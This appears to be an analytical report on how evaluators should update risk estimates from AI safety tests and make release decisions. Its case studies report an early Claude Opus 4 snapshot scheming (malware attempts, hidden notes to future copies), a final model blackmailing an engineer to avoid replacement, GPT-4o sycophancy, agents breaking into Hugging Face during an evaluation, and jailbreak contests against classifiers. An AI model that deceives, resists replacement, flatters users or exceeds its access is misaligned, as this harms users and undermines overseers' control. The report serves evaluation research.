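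METR's first scores for DeepSeek-V3 were too low, and it corrected them before publishing anything. It also warned that it had done only basic elicitation and had spent less time on this model than on others. It speculated that much more elicitation would not significantly change its results, but elsewhere that basic training to act as an agent could significantly raise the model's abilities. When METR later tested a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models, it spent about one workday on each and again said that better scaffolds might exist.

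A carefully worded conclusion can remain correct even if a better scaffold later produces a higher score. In its 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, METR found that neither model exceeded the best public model it had evaluated, but said it could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do.

Better elicitation can raise a score substantially. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. With 500 tasks, the 95% interval around the lower score runs only from about 29% to 37%, so someone who saw only that score would have had a precise estimate that was 29 points too low.

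Better elicitation multiplied the odds of success by 3.3 in that comparison. If the same factor applied to a dangerous task on which a weak set-up succeeds 5% of the time, a strong one would succeed about 15% of the time. A single model on a single benchmark is weak evidence for such a correction, and *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* starts from the hypothesis that scaffolds matter less for the most capable models. But applying the correction is probably more accurate than assuming no gap. An evaluator who treated the first score as a lower bound, and put some probability on a gap of this size, would not have been badly surprised.

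Unequal effort also distorts comparisons between models. In its research on time horizons, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest. Some of the apparent difference between models may therefore come from how hard the testers worked on each.

### A warning about an early snapshot

The Opus 4 case went the other way, with early results more alarming than later ones. Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It sometimes tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricate legal documents or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause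 a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo still advised against deploying the snapshot, even inside Anthropic, because it schemed so often.

Anthropic published this advice when it released Opus 4 in May 2025. Fortune (2025) correctly reported that the advice concerned an early version, but a reader could easily think it applied to the released model.

According to Anthropic, the snapshot's main fault was that it obeyed harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users interact with it. Most of Apollo's tests used prompts telling the model to pursue some goal "at any cost". Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the data and made several other changes, since it did not think the omission was the sole cause. In one of Anthropic's tests, a system prompt told the model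 to sell sham medical products through a medical advice app. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

Apollo was probably right about the snapshot it tested. Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests, although it notes that artificial details, such as toy company names, make the absolute level of risk uncertain. Apollo's finding no longer applied once Anthropic changed the model.

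The evidence that the final model was safer is weaker than the evidence against the snapshot, because Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. It inferred from its own similar scenarios that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. Some alarming behaviour remained. In one scenario, where the final model could avoid being replaced only by blackmailing an engineer, it did so in 84% of runs even when its replacement was said to share its values.

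Repeating Apollo's tests would have been unusually informative, because they had already detected this behaviour in the snapshot. Suppose, for illustration, that an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the fixes failed. If Anthropic's own scenarios would detect a failure 60% of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate to 15%. If Apollo's tests would detect it 95% of the time, a clean result lowers it to 2%. There is a good reason to trust Apollo's tests more. Anthropic had run its own assessments throughout fine-tuning, while it was making the fixes, so the final model may have been fitted to them, whereas Apollo's tests would have been closer to a held-out test.

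A sound update would have treated the two checkpoints separately. Apollo's result was almost conclusive about the snapshot. For the final model, it justified a higher prior estimate of risk and a repeat of the same tests.

### Biology studies that went out of date

In January 2024, two studies tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND red-team exercise that compared groups using a language model with groups using only the internet. RAND reported that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. According to DailyAI, the plans made with a model were slightly less viable than the others, and no team produced a workable plan.

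The other study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), involved 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned people in each group to use the internet alone or the internet with GPT-4. It concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. A forum post about the study had a stronger title, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs* on the viability of such attacks.

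Neither sample could support a finding of no effect. Walsh (2024) argued at the time against treating either study as conclusive, and reports that RAND's sample was 15 groups of three. Since the members of each group worked together, that is at most 15 independent trials. If none of the 15 groups produced a workable plan, the true success rate could still be as high as 18% under the rule for clean runs. Fewer than 15 groups had a language model, so the upper bound for those groups is higher.

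OpenAI's results suggested a slight increase in risk. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. If each group had 25 experts and individual scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the study would detect a true gain of 0.88 points only about 24% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 127 experts in each group.

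Under the same assumptions, the observed difference is about twice as likely if GPT-4 adds one point as if it adds nothing, and about 0.6 times as likely if it adds two points as if it adds nothing. The study should therefore have raised an evaluator's odds of a small benefit and modestly lowered the odds of a large one. An evaluator who read it as "no effect" would have wrongly lowered the odds of a small benefit.

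Both studies stopped being useful when stronger models arrived. By April 2025, 15 months later, OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team of virologists. In June 2025, Brent and McKelvey argued in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that models released in 2024 could already guide a motivated user toward a biological weapon. RAND published a version of their paper that December. Brent and McKelvey based the argument on conversations with three models, which gave accurate instructions for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They also warned that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security.

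RAND published a reassuring study in 2024 and an alarming one in 2025, but the second does not refute the first. All three models that Brent and McKelvey used in the 2025 study came out after January 2024, so their answers cannot show that the earlier study was wrong about earlier models. Brent and McKelvey also had no comparison group using only the internet, so their conversations show what a model can explain but not how much more a person achieves with it. The Active Site trial, which did have such a group, found no gain on its main measure in the summer of 2025. The early conclusion has therefore been overturned for knowledge of biology, but not clearly for laboratory work.

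Researchers have since examined abilities that the 2024 studies did not cover. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on choosing and operating specialised biological software. The agents could manage initial interactions with the software, and the researchers think this could lower the expertise a user needs.

Mouton said in 2024 that a null result for current models did not rule out danger from later ones. An evaluator can account for this by raising the estimate with each new generation. Suppose an early null result lowers a 20% estimate to 9%, and each new generation has a 15% chance of gaining the capability if the previous one lacked it. The estimate for the next generation would then be about 23%.

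| New generations since the test | Estimate without the test | Estimate after the null result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 9% |
| 1 | 32% | 23% |
| 2 | 42% | 34% |
| 3 | 51% | 44% |

After one generation, the estimate is higher than it was before the test. The old null result still matters, but by the third generation it changes the estimate by only seven points. The 15% is a guess and, given the record of AI forecasts, may be too low. An evaluator who updated soundly would not have relied on the January 2024 results in 2025, though they would not have known when the danger would arrive.

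### More people trying to break a safeguard

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two contests that seemed to have opposite results. Constitutional classifiers are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic invited outsiders to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to every question on a forbidden list. For a reward of up to $15,000, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months testing a prototype, and none succeeded.

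Anthropic then opened an improved version to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. By its count, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. The system held for five days, but four participants got through all eight questions on the last two. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and that a second was a borderline case.

Under Kaur's method, each participant counts as one trial, no matter how many of the 300,000 chats were theirs, because participants adapt to the system's answers. The table estimates the chance that a participant finds a universal jailbreak.

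| | After the private round | After both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks found | 0 by 183 people | 1 by 522 people |
| Observed rate | 0% | 0.19% |
| Estimate with a uniform prior | 0.54% | 0.38% |
| 95% upper bound | 1.6% | 0.9% |

The break raised the observed rate from zero, but the 338 failures that came with it lowered both the estimate and the upper bound. Someone who started with a uniform prior should have become slightly more confident that an individual attacker would fail.

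The break was not surprising either. After 183 failures, the uniform prior implies a 65% chance that at least one of the next 339 people would succeed. An optimist who had forecast a rate of 0.1%, and given that forecast the weight of 1,000 trials, should still have put the chance at 22%. If the true rate was one in 339, the private round had a 58% chance of finding nothing, or 44% counting by hours instead of people. The private result was therefore a sound limit on how often attackers succeed, but it could not show that no universal jailbreak existed. Anthropic did not claim that it could, and said in the same announcement that the classifiers might not stop every one.

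For a safeguard, however, one success can matter more than the success rate, because anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can share it. If each person has a 0.19% chance of finding one, there is an 85% chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attackers will.

The two rounds can't simply be pooled, because they tested different things. Anthropic had changed the system, partly because the prototype refused too many harmless requests. The private round had ten questions and the public one eight. An automatic grader also told the public participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic says this made the contest easier than a real attack. It also announced cash prizes on the third day of the public round, which increased the incentive to keep trying. The two rounds may also have counted participants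 differently. According to Anthropic's graph, 339 people passed the first question, which suggests that the public total leaves out anyone who failed it. If so, the true success rate per person was lower.

The definition of success matters about as much as these differences. Counting all four people who got the model to answer every question gives a success rate of 1.2%, four times the rate for universal jailbreaks alone. While the public round was still running, the software developer Simon Willison objected to the private round's definition, arguing that a method that worked on only some questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic's automated tests had already pointed to such gaps. Of 10,000 generated attacks, 4.4% got past the improved classifiers, compared with 86% that succeeded without classifiers.

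### Doubts that good metrics outweighed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour generally looked good, and a small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a comparison with the existing version) seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it despite this warning because users had responded well.

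OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later called the launch "the wrong call". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

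A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so good results on its other tests were only weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. The A/B test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward when training the update. People often like flattering answers, so a sycophantic model could be more likely than a good one to do well on the A/B test. In that case, a good result should raise suspicion.

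Suppose an evaluator starts with a 10% chance that an update is seriously sycophantic. With these invented figures, the evidence combines as follows:

1. The standard tests do not measure sycophancy, so they have a likelihood ratio of 1.
2. A sycophantic update does well in the A/B test 90% of the time and a normal one 60% of the time, for a ratio of 1.5.
3. Expert testers express unease about 40% of sycophantic updates and 10% of normal ones, for a ratio of 4.

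Multiplying the prior odds of 0.11 by 6 gives odds of 0.67, or a probability of 40%. An evaluator who ignored the testers and treated the A/B result as reassuring, with a ratio of 0.5, would instead have lowered the estimate to 5%. Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust its automated tests and A/B results over the testers, and this calculation supports that criticism.

However, the testers' warning was less clear at the time than it looks in hindsight. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The warning's value also depends on how often testers feel uneasy about harmless updates. If they feel uneasy about 40% of them, their unease has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the estimate is only 14%. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before its explanation. A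 record of what the testers thought of each would help to estimate this rate, though only roughly with five cases.

Weighing the reassuring results correctly might not have stopped the launch by itself, but it would have shown that they provided almost no evidence about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and already had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Testing for sycophancy directly was the obvious next step, but OpenAI added such tests only after withdrawing the update.

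### Why no reversal rate follows from these cases

All five cases are here because somebody revised an early conclusion, so they cannot show how often that happens. People write about reversals far more than about results that held up. METR's DeepSeek-V3 report contains a result that held up, which few histories of AI evaluation would include. METR suspected that the model might have memorised answers to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, so it reworded the questions and also obtained 18 that had never been public. The model did about as well on the reworded questions and around 10% better on the unpublished ones. The second check used too few questions to detect anything but a large problem, but together the two checks supported the original scores.

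Reversals can look common if they get more publicity than confirmations. Suppose evaluators produce 1,000 early results and only 2% are later reversed. If people hear about 80% of the reversals and 5% of the confirmations, they will know of 16 reversals and 49 confirmations, and will think that about a quarter of early results are reversed.

Other mistaken results go undetected because nobody repeats the test, especially when the first result was clean. A developer may also withdraw a model before anyone finds what the first test missed. Companies differ in how much they disclose, so one that publishes its mistakes will seem to make more of them than one that does not. The details of the Opus 4 warning, the safeguard contests and the GPT-4o launch all come from the developers.

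Four of the five revisions pointed toward more danger or capability, at least at first sight, but a different choice of cases could have changed that balance. The Opus 4 warning became less alarming, and a closer look at the contest lowers the estimated success rate. METR also notes that its DeepSeek-V3 score may be too high, because it discarded runs that ended in server errors, some of which the model's own careless actions may have caused. These examples add little to the case for expecting early tests to understate danger, which rests on how the tests work.

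To measure how often early results are reversed, evaluators would have to list the results before knowing how they turned out, define in advance what would count as a reversal, and retest every result on the list. They would also need to retest the original checkpoint alongside its successor. Otherwise they could not tell whether an early estimate was wrong or was right for the original checkpoint but no longer applied to the successor. Even 30 retests would give only a rough estimate of the reversal rate.

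## From a revised estimate to a decision

A developer with a launch date cannot wait for someone to measure how often early results are reversed. Suppose one red-team campaign that found nothing has lowered a 20% estimate to 9%. The developer must still choose whether to release the model, hold it back or test it further, and the right choice depends on both the 9% estimate and how bad each possible mistake would be.

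### The release rule

The developer could release a dangerous model or needlessly delay an acceptable one. Kaur divides the loss from the first mistake by the loss from the second to get the loss ratio, L. The loss from a needless delay can be set to 1. If L is 5 and the model has a 9% chance of being dangerous, releasing it has an expected loss of 0.09 × 5, or 0.45, and delaying it has an expected loss of 0.91, so the developer should release it. If L is 100, releasing it has an expected loss of about 9, so the developer should delay it. Two people who agree on the 9% can therefore disagree about the release if they use different values of L.

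Releasing is the cheaper choice when the odds of danger are no higher than 1/L. With L at 100, that means odds of one to 100, or a probability just under 1%. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the evidence must satisfy:

**likelihood ratio ≤ τ, where τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)**

For a 20% prior estimate and an L of 100, τ is 1 / (100 × 0.25), or 0.04. A null result from a campaign that detects 60% of capable models has a likelihood ratio of 0.4, which is ten times too high. Four independent null results like this would be enough, or two from a campaign that detects 90%. But if there is more than a 4% chance that the whole procedure cannot detect a dangerous model, no number of null results from it can justify release, because the likelihood ratio never falls below that chance.

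Statistical methods cannot determine L, and a developer's own figure may be lower than the public's because developers profit from an early launch while outsiders bear most of the harm. A developer can withdraw a model it hosts but not one whose weights people have downloaded, so L should be higher when the weights are released. A developer may also argue for a lower L when a rival is about to release an equally capable model, because a delay would then prevent little harm. But every developer could make this argument, and a regulator able to delay all of them should not lower L because of it.

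### How many clean trials the rule requires

The table applies the rule to a fixed set of independent prompts, with L at 100. The evaluator is now deciding whether the model has the dangerous harm rate at the top of the column or an acceptable rate half as high. The bottom row comes from Kaur, and the other rows use the same formula.

| Prior estimate | τ | Dangerous rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
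|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 330 | 3,319 | 33,213 | 332,144 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 639 | 6,433 | 64,373 | 643,771 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Disagreement about the stakes, L, matters less than it might seem, because the amount of testing required depends much more on the harm rate. At a 1% harm rate and a 20% prior, raising L from 10 to 1,000 increases the number of clean trials required from 182 to about 1,100, which is about six times as many. Reducing the harm rate by the same factor of 100 would require a hundred times as many trials.

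In the last column, every requirement exceeds the 100,000 prompts that Kaur treats as the practical limit. At that column's harm rate, 100,000 clean answers have a likelihood ratio of only about 0.61. An evaluator with a 20% prior needs a ratio of 0.04, so other evidence would have to supply a ratio of about 0.07. That evidence might come from an adaptive campaign with a measured detection rate. Alternatively, the developer could lower L by adding safeguards that reduce the harm from a wrong release.

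### When to stop testing

Requiring 639 clean answers would also reject too many good models. A model with the acceptable rate of 0.5% would give about three harmful answers in 639 prompts on average, and would pass only 4% of the time. The developer needs a rule that allows an occasional harmful answer without clearing dangerous models.

The sequential probability ratio test provides a stopping rule. The evaluator recalculates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when it crosses one of two thresholds fixed in advance. If the test compares a 1% rate of harmful answers with a 0.5% rate, each clean answer multiplies the ratio by 0.995 and each harmful answer doubles it, so one harmful answer cancels about 138 clean ones. *AgentAssay* gives formulas for the thresholds based on the two permitted error rates. If about 4% of dangerous models may pass and at most 10% of acceptable ones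 may fail, the thresholds are 0.04 and 9.6.

With these lines, testing a model at the acceptable rate takes about 1,800 prompts on average, while a test of fixed size would take about 2,900 to keep both errors within the same limits. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% of trials when the capability is absent. *AgentAssay* (2026), which concerns software agents whose performance may have declined, gives an example in which about 109 trials fall to 52 if the agent's performance has not declined. These are averages, and an individual run can last longer than the fixed test.

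Stopping early is misleading when the evaluator repeatedly checks an ordinary significance test. A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing a single test at the 5% level. If the evaluator checks after every prompt and stops at the first pass, that chance rises to about 12% within roughly 900 prompts, and with unlimited prompts the model would eventually pass. *ConSol* (2025) explains that each interim check is another opportunity for a false result, and recommends either a correction such as Bonferroni's or a sequential test.

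The likelihood ratio does not depend on why the team stopped, provided the team fixes the two rates beforehand and counts every trial. Even with unlimited testing, a dangerous model has at most a 4% chance of ever producing a ratio as low as 0.04. Statisticians call such guarantees "anytime-valid", and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies the idea to AI audits.

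None of this helps if the model changes between checks. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist discussed Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 and suspected that the company had an unstated rule, which was to run the same tests on successive snapshots, adjust the training, and release the model once enough tests passed. Under such a rule, each snapshot is a different model, partly fitted to the tests, so the trials can't be treated as one sequential test. The developer needs a held-out test instead.

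### Whether another week is worth the delay

Another week of testing is useful only if some result would change the decision. For the model at 9%, suppose a needless delay would last ten weeks, so one week is a loss of 0.1 on the scale where the full delay is a loss of 1. The table shows how much a further independent campaign would reduce the expected loss, assuming no false alarms.

| Detection rate of the new campaign | Estimate after another null result | Value if L = 5 | Value if L = 100 |
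|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.8% | 0.27 | 0 |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.5% | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.45 | 0.82 |

With L at 100, the developer would currently hold the model back, at an expected loss of 0.91. Suppose the new campaign detects the capability in 95% of models that have it. If it finds the capability, holding the model back is correct and incurs no loss. If it finds nothing, the developer releases the model, and the chance that the model has the capability and both campaigns missed it is 0.09 × 0.05, or about 0.45%. Multiplying by L gives an expected loss of 0.45. The new campaign therefore reduces the expected loss by about 0.46, far more than the 0.1 lost by delaying a week to run it.

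The 60% campaign has no value at L = 100, because the developer would hold the model back whatever the results. At L = 5 the developer currently plans to release the model, so the same campaign is valuable because it could prevent a mistake. High stakes can therefore make a weak test useless, which is a reason to improve the test.

A series of weak tests can have value even when a single one has none. Null results from three independent 60% campaigns would lower the estimate to 0.6% and permit release. Together the campaigns are worth about 0.33, barely more than the 0.3 lost to the three-week delay, and they are worth less if they share a blind spot.

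### Moving up quickly and down slowly

Cautious evaluators may be inclined to raise a risk estimate quickly after bad news and lower it slowly after good news. Part of this asymmetry follows from Bayes' rule when the test misses many capable models. If a campaign detects 60% of capable models and wrongly flags 1% of incapable ones, a finding multiplies the odds of danger by 60, while a null result divides them by only 2.5. If the detection rate rose to 99%, the asymmetry would disappear, because both results would move the odds by a factor of 99.

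The rule of thumb can be wrong for harm rates, because above Kaur's crossing rate a clean run is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer.

An evaluator who applies Bayes' rule but then shrinks the downward update makes an error. For example, if the rule lowers a 20% estimate to 9% after a null result and raises it to 100% after a finding, an evaluator who moves only halfway down stops at 14.5%. Null results occur 88% of the time, so the evaluator's average estimate after testing is about 25%. The estimate before testing should equal the average expected afterward, so this evaluator should have started at 25%.

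Unequal losses are the other legitimate source of asymmetry. When L is 100, one confirmed finding is enough to stop a release, but an evaluator who starts from a 20% prior needs evidence that divides the odds by 25 before approving one. This caution belongs in the threshold, where other people can see it and dispute it.

Adding caution to both the probability estimate and L, the number of times worse a wrong release is than a delay, counts it twice. Suppose an evaluator believes the risk is 20% but enters 50% to be safe, then applies an L of 100. Release now requires 915 clean trials instead of 639, the same as if the evaluator had kept the 20% and set L at 400. If the evaluator also gives clean trials half their proper weight, the requirement rises to about 1,830, which corresponds to an L of 40,000. Few people who said a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a delay would endorse that.

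Raising an estimate to correct a known bias is different from raising it because underestimating the risk would do more harm than overestimating it. If testers used weak elicitation, or if recent forecasts have consistently been too low, a higher estimate is more accurate. Evaluators can distinguish the two by asking whether they would make the same correction if both mistakes were equally harmful.

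### What the frameworks require

The EU's Code of Practice gives guidelines for testing time and staff but sets no number of trials. Developers should define acceptable risk in advance. They must also estimate when their models will reach the next tier of risk, and may give ranges or probability distributions. They should apply a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation, and for later gains in capability. Developers choose the size of the margin and must justify it. An evaluator who has already raised an estimate to correct for poor elicitation should not widen the margin for the same reason.

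According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. A substantially different version followed on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, includes a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also had the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

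In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic combines prior evidence with test results but states the main conclusions in words. It argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Three of the four supporting claims work like a prior estimate and are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, and how the company trained the models in question. The fourth is based on the alignment assessment.

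How good that assessment must be depends on what "very unlikely" means. Suppose the first three claims together justify an estimate of 20%. If "very unlikely" means 2%, the assessment must detect about 92% of such models. If it means 5%, a detection rate of 79% is enough. Without numbers, readers cannot check whether the assessment justifies the conclusion. The same report also lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, so anyone comparing it with an earlier report needs to check whether the thresholds changed as well as the evidence.

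Academic guidelines come closer to a numerical standard. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, and calls for confidence intervals and sensitivity analyses. This is a sensible defence against false discoveries, but a release decision needs a standard that varies with the stakes. With L at 100, evidence that doubles an estimate of 0.9% should stop a release, even though it would be far too weak to establish that AI helps people cause harm.

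Gaps in company frameworks can also affect the law. GovAI reports that these frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

### Testing throughout development

A release rule is of limited use if the danger comes before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) observed that many company policies, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, focused on testing before public launch. Like crash-testing, this approach works when the main risk is to the customer, as it is with cars.

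Apollo Research made the case more forcefully in September 2026, after OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argued that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally, for instance if the model tries to corrupt its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and its response to warnings, which nobody can assess by testing the model alone. A developer should therefore apply the release rule first to internal use, with a separate estimate of L.

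Apollo Research had argued more fully in July, in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), that a scheming model escapes detection in its final form only if it both chooses safe moments to act and reasons in ways that people cannot interpret. An earlier checkpoint might still lack one of these abilities. Apollo thinks scheming is probably much easier to detect during training, though it is very uncertain about this, and it intends to offer training-run assessments itself.

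The proposed tests on earlier checkpoints can run alongside training, so they need add little or no delay to the release. They may also reveal dangers that more final tests would miss. However, a bad result from an early checkpoint is only indirect evidence about the final one, as with the Opus 4 snapshot. Apollo therefore also wants developers to record what they saw during training and what they changed in response. Without such a record, a series of reasonable fixes can amount to training the model to hide the warning signs.

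GovAI recommends continuous assessments inside developers, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a first trial, now under way, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying training, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work, which readers will need to know to decide how much weight to give a null result.

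### Recording the update in advance

Evaluators can prevent much later argument by writing down how they will respond to results before they see any. Anthropic did part of this for a red-teaming goal. In February 2026 it committed to building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that found at least as many serious jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. It said it had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. The dated goal makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. But the test was whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves room for judgement, and "moderate confidence" is too vague to calculate an update from.

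A fuller record for a dangerous capability would work as follows.

1. Define the claim, including who would misuse the model, with what tools and for how long. Record the checkpoint, the prior estimate and the evidence behind it.
2. State L and calculate τ.
3. Run the procedure on positive controls and on models known to be acceptable. Record both success rates and the chance of a shared blind spot.
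4. Decide what counts as one trial, when testing will stop, and what estimate and action will follow each possible result.
5. File the record with an outside party before testing starts.

Suppose the prior estimate is 20%, L is 100 and the developer plans two campaigns. Each detects 90% of capable models and raises a false alarm for 1% of incapable ones. There is also a 2% chance that both are blind to a dangerous model, and they are otherwise independent. The evaluator can complete this table in advance:

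| Result | Chance beforehand | Likelihood ratio | New estimate | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither campaign finds the capability | 79% | 0.03 | 0.8% | Release |
| One does | 5% | 8.9 | 69% | Hold and try to reproduce the finding |
| Both do | 16% | About 7,900 | Over 99.9% | Hold and add safeguards |

The three estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 20%, as they should. The decision also depends on how likely the blind spot is. If its probability were 10% instead of 2%, two null results would leave the estimate at about 2.7%, and the developer would have to hold the model back or find a different kind of test.

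After testing, the evaluator should report the exact numbers of trials and harmful results, counted in the same units, with the number of answers per prompt and the correlation between those answers. Kaur's reporting template includes all of these, as well as the success rates on dangerous and acceptable models, the prior odds and L. Kaur says laboratories already have the data it requires. The report should also list every campaign and checkpoint tested, including abandoned ones, and explain any departure from the plan. If the developer changes the model after the tests, the evaluator should start a new record and use the old result to help set the new prior estimate.
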